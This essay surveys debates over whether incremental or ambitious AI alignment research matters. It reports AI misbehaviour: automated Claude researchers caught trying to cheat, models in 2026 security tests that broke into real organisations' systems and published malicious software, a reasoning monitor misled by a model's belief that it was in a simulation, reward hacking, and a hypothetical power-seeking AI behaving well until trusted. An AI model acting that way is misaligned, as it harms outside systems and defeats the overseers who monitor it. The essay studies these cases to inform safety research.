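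Wentworth's other mechanism is "flinching away". Carol, another imaginary researcher, is studying ELK when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Tampering would make some failures undetectable, so nobody could fix them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that her easier problem will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the hard ones, or that it "will make useful marginal progress". The second justification is roughly the wall view, which Wentworth treats as a symptom of flinching away.

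His remedy is to recruit different people. He blames the field's condition mainly on its reliance on effective altruism clubs at universities, which supply what he calls pretty standard science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks a person needs roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see where to start on the hard problems. He has only an undergraduate degree himself and doesn't think the qualification matters, but his own attempts at training people persuaded him that nothing can replace the years of study. He would also keep the newcomers mostly separate from the existing field, and he found a promising example in ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

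Many readers objected to being diagnosed as flinching. Wentworth writes that people who flinch will always find a rationalisation, and that anyone who argues them out of one will soon hear another. A researcher can't answer this, because every defence of the work counts as more evidence of flinching. One commenter pointed out a testable consequence. If Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince good researchers that their projects were doomed, and the commenter was pretty sure he couldn't. They also thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. Someone else defended Wentworth by suggesting that flinching warps perception, so that a researcher who has talked herself out of one danger also stops seeing related ones. That may be true of some people, but it makes the theory even harder to test.

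Leo Gao gave a different reply, agreeing that much of the research is poor but denying that this settles the argument. Gao compared alignment with the effort to make AI more capable. Many language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding, and they had some reason to, since early networks failed at basic reasoning. But neural networks turned out to be the way forward, even though most papers at any large machine-learning conference contribute nothing to AGI. So a field can advance alarmingly fast even if most of its work is rubbish, and progress on a hard problem doesn't have to look like an attack on its core.

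Wentworth agreed that 90% of everything is bad, but he worried that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao answered that the same had been true of capabilities research, where academics thought little of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had exempted interpretability from most of his criticism. He still called scalable oversight and several other popular directions basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people, except perhaps as propaganda for the cause.

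Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the conference that Wentworth praised, was flattered but had mixed feelings about being pulled into what he called an "alignment culture war". He considers mathematical theory neglected and possibly crucial, but he found the blanket dismissal of other work silly and uninformed. His examples of dismissed work included research on debate, and demonstrations of alarming behaviour that probably influence policy more than any long essay on theory. He also feared that antagonising people would make it harder to win support for theory. A later reviewer on LessWrong complained that Wentworth had got the trainees' technical background wrong, and that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible choice to prioritise tractable work.

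Wentworth's two mechanisms seem plausible to me as explanations of why easy problems are popular, but they don't show that working on those problems won't help. He concedes that, under the selection model, the easy problems might also be the right ones. Bob may have picked debate because it gave him quick results, but debate may still work. To show that it won't, one needs Soares's argument about what happens when systems become much more capable.

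A more modest case for Wentworth's recommendation doesn't assume that anyone is flinching. Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that research on current models is valuable, but pointed out that far fewer people work on theory, so an additional researcher probably adds more there. Wall thinkers like this kind of argument about marginal value, and here it favours an ambitious project.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

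Soares doubts that a field working on the wrong problems would gain as much as it should from hiring more people for the right ones, because alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". If they stacked perfectly, doubling their number would halve the time to a solution. He thinks that people with a promising idea of their own mostly start a new line of research and don't speed up anybody else's.

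In his survey of plans, he guessed that a few of his colleagues' projects, at the pace of the previous decade, would need about a century to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align one. He allowed that early breakthroughs might shorten this, or that somebody might get lucky if fifty people were trying instead of three to six.

Commenters disagreed about whether the subject or the community was at fault. Some said that the space of possible approaches is enormous, few people have any intuition about where to look, and each new person's intuition is likely to differ. Others partly blamed the habits of LessWrong, where people prefer to reinvent an idea in their own notation because it is more fun and wins more approval. Academics have to build on each other's work because they would struggle to publish if they did the same.

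Researchers who never collaborate can still help each other in one sense, because each gives the field another chance of a big success. One reader simulated this and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The reader had assumed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are vastly better than the rest, and the finding depends on that assumption. With a Pareto distribution of exponent α, the expected best of n attempts grows roughly as

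n^(1/α).

Doubling the attempts therefore multiplies the best result by about 1.9 if α is 1.1, but only by 1.4 if α is 2. If the quality of results followed a bell curve instead, going from 100 attempts to 200 would raise the expected best result from 2.5 standard deviations above average to about 2.7.

The same reader noted that Soares's point holds if every attempt takes a minimum time. If a theory of minds needs fifteen years of thought and superintelligence arrives in ten, no number of groups will finish in time. But Soares also wrote that he would start to think the odds were in humanity's favour if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, each of which would solve a big part of the problem if it succeeded, even if he believed in none of them individually.

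This makes the stacking argument hard to use against incremental work. Ambitious theory stacks badly, but incremental researchers share models, benchmarks and software, and can build on a result within weeks. Someone who accepts Soares's point has a good reason to want more time, which fits MIRI's turn from theory to campaigning for a halt, but no extra reason to think that small improvements are useless.

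### Will current methods fail on stronger systems?

Soares's and Wentworth's case against incremental research depends on a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* explains what someone has to believe to make that prediction. Olah's drawing of possible difficulties has five labels: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P vs NP (an unsolved question in theoretical computer science) and impossible. The post suggests that to put alignment beside P vs NP, it helps a lot to believe that much of today's safety work will contribute nothing to controlling a superintelligence, and that success requires some abstract advance that at most a few people are pursuing.

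The post's author finds this a little implausible, because engineers in most fields make things safe by adding precautions and patching holes rather than by making one great discovery. With help from Claude and ChatGPT, he estimates that people have spent 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety so far, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 on steam engine safety and more than three million on Apollo and the rocketry that led to it. He guesses that alignment is 10 to 20% done. All these numbers are very rough, and the last is little more than a feeling. I find it striking that he rejects much of the bridge view and still expects the field to miss its deadline.

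Others have become much less worried about AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

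Advocates of large goals had reasons for this view. As recently as 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether an AI could ever learn human values, since the leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. But language models learn from human writing and seem to pick up a good understanding of those values. Progress has also come in small steps, over many versions of many models, so researchers have been able to make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue, because new models cost so much and improve so gradually that no single one will give anybody a decisive advantage.

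Models' understanding of human values is weaker evidence against Soares than it looks. His concern was how to make an AGI act on a chosen goal, not whether it would understand what people want, and in 2022 he was already warning that researchers would take comfort from models that answer moral questions well. The gradual progress is stronger evidence, because a "sharp left turn" means a sudden break between abilities and good behaviour. Each year in which the two improve together makes such a break a little less likely, though it can't rule one out.

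Soares also said in 2022 that he didn't expect much more warning than people already had, so he didn't come up with this argument after the models turned out to be well behaved. But the prediction has the drawback that nobody can test it until it is too late. Also, anyone who discounts good behaviour in current models can't make much of their bad behaviour either.

People doing incremental work are more cautious than Garriga-Alonso. Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem was overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody had seen how well current methods would work on them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was pleasantly surprised by how well basic oversight methods had worked, but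 he expects a lot to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. All three seem to accept a mild version of Soares's premise, but unlike him, they think today's work will help them when models reach that level.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI could now do some of this work itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe the experiment. They chose ten failures, including deception, breaches of privacy and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model with it, and look at the score before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method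 had covered,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and the copies tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that left any one of them unimproved therefore got nothing.

The best methods covered between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method, did worse. The comparison favors Claude, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also found Claude trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

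On problems like these, researchers evidently can build on each other's work. The copies of Claude shared a forum and a leaderboard and extended each other's code. Each copy cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. If the dangers that matter can be measured, the field may soon have as much labour as it can use. But Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on. Wentworth could fairly say that Anthropic has added a great deal of labour where progress is easy to measure rather than where it is most needed.

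Another part of the experiment came closer to the disputed case. Anthropic's earlier study *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had also looked at how AI could help people oversee models smarter than themselves. In the new experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its fixes closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker system can improve a stronger one, at least when people have already written the tests that define improvement. Anthropic did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. That is the next experiment to run for anyone who takes Soares seriously, because he worries that alignment won't survive later growth in ability.

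Events in the summer of 2026 also provided evidence that current alignment is worse than benchmarks suggest. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations in earlier tests. In each test, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

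In the worst of the Anthropic cases, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of anything so severe. Nobody had tested the models on a security exercise that had no permitted way to succeed and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

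That is a failure of alignment to generalise, and it happened in models far short of superintelligence. It undermines the view that a model is safe if it scores well on tests for known failures. But these models pursued their assigned goal too hard, whereas Soares predicts that a system will end up with a different goal. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide what they had done. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all of its incidents.

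The aftermath gives some support to both sides. Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In incremental work, a failure is supposed to be followed by a better model, as happened here, although 30% is still a lot and the newer models acted only after stating that the situation was simulated. But people could learn from the incident only because they survived it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. I think this is closer to what Soares fears than the break-in was, because it shows a system misleading its overseer, apparently without trying to.

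How much incremental research matters for superintelligence depends partly on how capable a system people have in mind. *PSA*, a 2026 LessWrong post, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The people who wrote it soon conceded that its original title had been needlessly provocative. One respondent estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, and explained that many of them aim to align systems slightly smarter than people and rely on those systems to help with the next ones, rather than find a method that works at every level of ability. The respondent thought that policy makers and machine-learning researchers underrate foundational work, and had spent a lot of time with the standard arguments against incremental work, but still called it "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

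If AI abilities keep growing in small steps, that plan needs each generation of methods to last only until the next, but it could fail the first time abilities jump. Another commenter on the same post accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but still preferred it because the only way to experiment on a superintelligence is to build one.

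## Why do advocates of incremental work see ambitious efforts as a distraction?

Someone who takes Soares's prediction seriously can still think it a mistake to put people and money into a treaty or a full theory of minds. The usual reason is opportunity cost, the good those people and that money would otherwise have done. This objection was weak ten years ago, when anyone who wanted to make AI safer had few other useful things to do, but advocates of incremental work think there are now plenty.

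### Work that is ready to do

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that July, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalled AI safety around 2016 as a frustrating field in which people either theorised about systems that didn't exist yet or tried to persuade others to worry. He later wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and titled one "Call to vigilance" because he had no action to call for. At Open Philanthropy he often couldn't tell whether the work he funded had achieved anything.

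He thinks people in the field haven't noticed how much this has changed. Many can now do what he calls "well-scoped object-level work", which means a job with a manager, a definite aim, and a way to find out whether they succeeded. He listed 39 such projects and said they were only the ones he knew about.

| Project | How it should lower the risk |
|---|---|
| Training models to have hidden bad aims | Researchers can try out methods of detection and cure on cases where they know the answer |
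| Testing whether a model can hide its abilities | Developers learn whether they can believe their other tests |
| Training AIs to be good at alignment research in particular | The first very capable AIs help with safety as well as with building stronger AIs |
| Guarding AI research against sabotage by AIs or staff | Nobody can secretly make the next model loyal to themselves |
| Deciding when people may lie to an AI, and how to make it a promise it can believe | A misaligned AI has a reason to come forward and report on others |
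| Tracking how many people have intense relationships with AIs | Society notices if AIs are gaining loyal human allies |
| Stockpiling masks and other protective equipment | Fewer people die if somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon |

The last three need little or no machine learning. Karnofsky's favourite technical example concerns reward hacking. A model that has to write an app may just write in the expected answers, so that the app appears to work. One remedy, which he said apparently helps, is to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, then tell it in real use that they aren't. Training then does less to reinforce the habit of doing what people don't want. Researchers can tell whether the remedy worked by counting the tricks before and after.

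Researchers can be nearly, but not completely, sure whether a remedy for a model's tricks has worked. Karnofsky admitted that a remedy might just teach the model to hide its tricks, though he thought the models of 2025 were clumsy enough for researchers to put some limit on how much the models were hiding. That reassurance weakens as models improve. Earlier in the same interview, he said that an AI that wanted power might do best by behaving perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything, and he thought this would leave alignment researchers in an almost impossible position. Clear feedback on today's tricks would be much less useful against such an AI than it seems.

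Karnofsky's case for modest goals draws on his experience with farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy began working on it, many activists were protesting with fake blood, handing out leaflets in favour of veganism and hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who thought they would have more success pressuring companies. Groups it funded asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and a handful of protesters was often enough to get a promise. Karnofsky guessed that companies had kept half of these promises or more, and he generally considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. It worked because the changes cost companies little and gave the hens a nontrivial benefit. He thinks AI companies could take many cheap precautions too, and that people who are "going for the home run" shouldn't pass these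 up.

But a hen that leaves its cage is better off even if every other hen stays in one, whereas an easy precaution at one AI company may achieve nothing if a superintelligence at another company escapes control. The comparison shows that companies give way more easily than governments, but it depends on small gains adding up, which bridge thinkers dispute. Karnofsky himself sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

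A closer precedent is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to have certain safeguards in place before its models reach certain levels of ability. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, found that promises worked best when they were demanding but achievable. For instance, Anthropic's security team said it couldn't meet the new policy without more staff, and got them. Promises worked less well when they effectively committed one company to stop while its rivals continued, because companies had made them without thinking through whether they would keep them. Karnofsky wanted future versions to drop some of these promises and be less specific about safeguards.

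That advice is convenient for a company that wants to stay in the AI race, and Karnofsky has a large interest in Anthropic's success because his wife is its president and one of its founders. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the tens and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern completely legitimate and said that people shouldn't trust him, but should check whether his arguments make sense. The stake is a reason to be more careful with his views on pauses and on working for AI companies, though it has little bearing on whether people should stockpile masks.

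His objection to ambitious work is mild. He hopes that the people campaigning for a strict international regime succeed, although he finds some of them ineffective. He would move only a little effort away from American federal policy, which looked unpromising to him in 2025. He also doubts that more public discussion of the danger achieves much. When he sees people in the field celebrating, he sometimes wonders whether they are pleased because the risk has gone down or because somebody agrees with them.

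### Arguing with people who know the details

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks modest goals also make people think more clearly. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), he calls people who want costly restrictions on AI "radicals" and people like himself "moderates". He spends most of his time looking for inexpensive measures that AI companies could take, and for ways to get them to spend slightly more. He works outside the companies, and believes that working inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

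He argues that the difference comes from whom each group has to persuade. Moderates talk to company researchers, who know a great deal about AI. These researchers notice bluffing, attack the weak step in an argument, and often have something to teach the moderates. Moderates make specific requests and see whether anyone acts on them. They also have to learn dull facts, such as how internal politics affects safety work at different companies, because those facts can determine whether a small change succeeds. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and pay attention only briefly. Catchy, confident claims do well with that audience, so radicals who start out careful face little pressure to stay careful. One commenter agreed, but added that for ten years people had been accusing LessWrong of the opposite fault, caring so much about sound reasoning that it never got anything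 done.

If Shlegeris is right, a community that turns to campaigning loses some of its ability to notice its own mistakes. But he wrote the post in about twenty minutes, and he says the advantages he describes aren't a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He is also excited about many radical projects.

The most important reply in the comments was that demanding details can also lead people astray. In one commenter's account, someone claims that superintelligence could cause human extinction. There is no superintelligence to experiment on and no finished theory of one, so the claim can't rest on firm technical evidence. A listener who usually works with narrower claims finds a step in the argument that is wrong or unsupported. The speaker thinks the mistake makes no difference to the conclusion, and that getting every such detail right might take a decade. The listener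 decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject and returns to smaller questions, and the danger gets no further attention.

Another commenter answered that people who like abstraction typically fail by ignoring details, and that solutions to alignment will depend on those details. The first commenter replied that there probably isn't time to work everything out, so governments will have to understand the danger from incomplete arguments. This seems right, since a government that waits for proof may not get it before a catastrophe happens. It also makes Shlegeris's worry more pressing, because a government that has to act on incomplete arguments depends heavily on the judgement of the people making them, and he thinks campaigning makes that judgement worse.

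Several readers suspected that the advantages Shlegeris listed come from working on an easy problem. One pointed out that nearly everything on the list is even more true of working as a physicist, and nobody thinks that physics is therefore the way to prevent an AI catastrophe. The objection resembles Wentworth's streetlight argument. Shlegeris's argument isn't enough to answer it, because one must also show that cheap measures at AI companies matter.

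Another reader questioned this feedback, arguing that people at AI companies correct a moderate's errors according to their own view of the world. Over time he may come to accept constraints that they consider fixed and stop defending assumptions that they never question. Friendship adds to this, because it is hard to believe that one's friends are doing harm. Someone replied that moderates deal mainly with the companies' safety researchers, who mostly aren't doing anything harmful, but conceded that those researchers may have absorbed some of their employers' views.

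Yudkowsky attacked moderates for their forecasting record. He asked how people at Open Philanthropy had come to believe "bio anchors", a 2020 report that estimated when AI would become transformative, partly by comparing computers with brains. Its median estimate was 2050. In his view, they were selecting conclusions that sounded reasonable to their friends. Others objected that the report's range of dates was very wide, with roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and that most readers hadn't taken it as settled. One also pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate tactics. This answers most of Yudkowsky's criticism, since a safeguard is just as useful if its inventor once made a poor forecast. But people do feel pressure to sound reasonable, and those whose job is to persuade company staff presumably feel it more than most.

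There is also some evidence of what moderates have achieved. When a commenter asked for examples, the reply was that AI companies were researching AI control and planning to some extent to adopt it, with Google DeepMind's safety plan as evidence. AI control means getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it turns out to be misaligned. The commenter thought the idea was fairly obvious and wondered whether the companies might have reached it anyway, but added that companies in a hurry often skip obvious things unless an outsider pushes them. Nobody in the thread could measure how much the push mattered. Even when people can see clearly whether a company has adopted a measure, they can't tell from that alone whether it would have done so anyway or whether the measure lowers the risk.

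### Many partial causes

In their series of posts *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) argued that searching for one decisive solution reflects a misunderstanding of how safety works. They treat AI companies, the research community and neural networks as complex systems, in which so many parts affect each other that people can rarely trace an outcome to a single cause. They therefore see safety as depending on many factors, such as an organisation's culture, its budget for safety and the competition it faces. Someone who insists that every project have a direct path to human survival will overlook work that improves these factors. Bailey's standards for evaluations, whose benefit he couldn't fully spell out, are the kind of work this view favours.

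Suppose a catastrophe requires five failures, such as a flawed training method, a weak test, a rushed manager, an inattentive monitor and a slow regulator. If each has a 50% chance of happening and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is about 3.1%. Reducing the chance of any one failure to 40% lowers the total to 2.5%, a fifth less, and nobody has to know which of the five matters most. By contrast, if survival requires solving ten problems, solving only one achieves almost nothing. Much of the disagreement between wall thinkers and bridge thinkers could be described as a dispute over whether several things must go wrong for people to lose control or several things must go right for them to keep it.

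Safety engineers have good reasons for the first picture, but they mostly work with equipment that doesn't try to get around its safeguards. A misaligned superintelligence might look for weaknesses such as a tired inspector, and if it could fool one safeguard it could probably fool the rest, so the five failures would no longer be independent. The case for partial causes is therefore much stronger for AIs of roughly human ability than for the systems Soares has in mind.

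Karnofsky's hopeful scenario relies on this difference. In it, the first AIs of about human ability are somewhat misaligned, but most aren't seeking power, so fairly simple precautions are enough to get honest work from them. A few months of that work could amount to millions of person-years of research on alignment and security before anything far more capable arrives. Even partial success would help, because several careful companies could use their own AIs to find and stop a rogue one elsewhere. He gives humanity roughly even odds of avoiding catastrophe even if it stays as reckless as it is now, which he thinks is about as reckless as it could be. The precautions in this scenario don't have to work against a superintelligence, but companies do need those few months, and one in a close race might not take them.

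### The record of large plans

Some critics doubt ambitious projects because of flaws they see in earlier ones. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, recalled that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Such an AI would have had to keep its concern for human welfare while repeatedly rewriting itself. Dai thinks humans are bad at strategy and philosophy in general, and he cited the plan as evidence that MIRI is no exception. He says he criticised the plan when most people on the forum supported it.

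The early ambition is well documented, but how long it lasted is less certain. Richard Ngo, whose essay praising the early community's clarity had started the discussion, suspected Dai of overstating how far MIRI's strategy had been to build AGI itself, and asked for evidence that it still planned to do so in 2016. Dai pointed to a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013 and said he couldn't remember or find any clear retraction until much later. His only other evidence was his recollection that, some time after 2016, a researcher who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 told him the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a narrower goal, an AGI that would carry out one decisive task instead of looking after humanity's interests in general.

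Ngo's main answer was that the plan failed gracefully. Its first step was to solve "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions, before spending large amounts of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. MIRI never completed that step, so it never took the dangerous ones. Ngo thinks that if MIRI had succeeded, its researchers would have understood agency much better and been less confused about strategy. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of recklessness, but it depends on MIRI having waited for the theory, and the recollection about recruiting casts some doubt on that.

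A plan that does no damage can still waste its researchers' time. One early contributor to agent foundations wrote in the same discussion that the field is extremely fun but has little connection to the AIs that companies are now developing, though he left it to others to say whether it should be funded. But very few people worked on the plan, and Karnofsky's own account of the period suggests that they weren't giving up much, since there was hardly any well-scoped safety work to do. Researchers on the same project today would give up more because they have better alternatives.

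By 2024, complaints about abstract argument were common in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published that year by the research non-profit FAR.AI, draws on 17 semi-structured interviews with experts. Some respondents complained that the community had relied too much on theory, kept too much to itself and put people off with extreme views. Some considered the campaign for a pause unhelpful. But others blamed the community for neglecting policy in its early years, or for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race. A wall thinker and a bridge thinker could each find support in the interviews. Because the sample was small and not random, the interviews show which criticisms were circulating in early 2024 better than how many people held them.

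### Failure and distraction

An effort can be almost certain to fail without distracting anybody. To call it a distraction, a critic has to show that the people and money involved would otherwise have done more good. Let b be the amount by which they would lower the risk if they all did incremental work, and f the share of them that would actually do so. Let p be the ambitious effort's chance of success and B the amount by which success would lower the risk. Compared with what would have happened without it, the effort does harm if

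f × b > p × B.

Suppose a ten-person campaign has a one in a thousand chance of lowering the risk by 20 percentage points, an expected reduction of 0.02 points. Ten people doing incremental research would lower it by 0.05 points. If all ten would otherwise have been researchers, the campaign leaves the expected risk 0.03 points higher than their research would have. If only three would have been, their research would have lowered the risk by 0.015 points, so the campaign does slightly better. If none would have been, no research is lost, and the campaign leaves the risk no higher even if it has no chance of success.

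Critics of ambitious work usually argue about p and say much less about f, which varies a great deal. A grant-maker can quickly move money from a campaign to a laboratory, but a good campaigner may make a poor engineer. Karnofsky's career advice also emphasizes personal fit. When several jobs all seem valuable and nobody can tell which would do the most good, he tells people to choose the one where they would thrive. The opportunity-cost argument therefore applies best to donors' money and to the few people who could do either kind of work well.

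Groups in the field also share a reputation. Karnofsky recalled that many people in AI safety briefly promoted a licensing regime for AI. He believes that Anthropic would have damaged its credibility by joining them, and that there would still have been no licences. A failed campaign can do harm even when the people in it would not otherwise have done anything more useful, because politicians may take the next, more modest request less seriously.

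An ambitious campaign can also help incremental work. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that as people become more frightened about AI, companies will feel pressure to adopt more small measures, and that these measures serve as prototypes for the rules an ambitious regime would need. In terms of the formula, a campaign can raise b, and incremental work can raise p. A campaign could therefore be worth more than p × B even if it never gets its treaty, provided it leaves the people negotiating with AI companies in a stronger position.

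## Has incremental safety research sped up the AI race?

Soares and Wentworth think that most alignment research on current models will do nothing to control a superintelligence. Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to bring powerful AI closer. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In 2026 he began a series of LessWrong posts about where he thinks the field went wrong. The August instalment, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), describes how "alignment research" came to include work that made AI more capable.

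### How the label stretched

The alignment community nominally planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). According to Ngo, the plan never guided MIRI much. In 2015 Soares described MIRI's research as a search for what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. But as effective altruists moved into the field, researchers more often justified a project by how much better the world would be with it than without it. Bailey's wall thinkers reason in much the same way.

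Ngo objects that people can bend such estimates to suit themselves. The future could go many ways, and the past could have gone many ways without a given researcher's work, so someone who wants a job for the money or prestige can usually find a scenario in which taking it helps. Ngo includes himself, writing that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also writes that he once strongly downvoted a critic's post, and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating the company.

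Other people could have caught these rationalisations, but Ngo thinks the community was too charitable, and too afraid of criticising powerful people, to say publicly that anyone's reasoning looked motivated. "Alignment research" then grew to cover almost anything somebody could connect to a good outcome. He calls this pessimization, meaning a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

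He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because knowing that would require the large-scale reasoning about consequences that he distrusts. He is confident only that neither people who pessimize nor communities that fail to hold them to account can be trusted with great power.

Some evidence suggests that the field had become less strict about separating safety research from capabilities research. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post arguing that making AI safe may reduce its performance less than researchers once predicted, reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. But nearly all useful AI research has some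 probability of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could reject the first statement and still think that WebGPT, discussed below, was a bad idea.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ngo's main example is a training method. Developers can't easily write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which one they will pick. If the reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

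1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being the one a person prefers, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly.

Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike wanted RLHF for safety reasons. Around 2018 each of them had a proposal for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise an AI on tasks they can't check unaided, and they justified RLHF as a first step towards it. Early experiments taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. A series of papers on language models followed, leading up to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo thinks the next step towards scalable oversight more or less never came. He also thinks a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done very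 little in the RLHF papers differently.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that starting with RLHF was good science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, he argued, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or the improvement came entirely from the human labels. This is a fair defence of the first papers, but it doesn't explain why anyone had to turn the method into a product.

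The path from the papers to ChatGPT is fairly well documented. In 2021 John Schulman of OpenAI was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models that can look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It had the same question-and-answer format and RLHF training but not the unreliable browsing, and it also drew on InstructGPT. ChatGPT grew faster than any product before it and brought many billions of dollars into AI.

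At DeepMind and Anthropic, as at OpenAI, people who described their work as alignment built large language models and then made them pleasant to talk to. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described training a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

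In a 2023 defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano argued that the method hadn't mattered much to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning to train it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo answers with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. RLHF appeared to improve the answers more, in those raters' judgment, than making the model over a hundred times bigger.

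This result counts against Christiano's claim that imitation would have done as well only if the bigger model had already gone through supervised training. If it was plain GPT-3, the comparison shows that some training on how to answer people beats none, which Christiano never denied. Ngo reads a chart in the accompanying paper as showing that the bigger model had received supervised training. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, suggested to him that the small model had probably overfitted, meaning that it had learned to please those particular raters. Ngo also cites Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged" answers, but Sydney may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

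Christiano's defence also covers only part of Ngo's case. Even if Christiano is right that supervised learning would have been enough, ChatGPT still inherited much of its code from WebGPT, according to Ngo, and people had joined that project because they believed it would help with alignment.

It is less clear whether anyone should have seen this coming. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of incremental research, had praised one of the RLHF papers, on summarising text, when it came out. He liked that the researchers had realised their method would break down if they optimised too hard against the reward model, and had measured how much. Ngo called Yudkowsky's praise a surprising and useful fact, and said it moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

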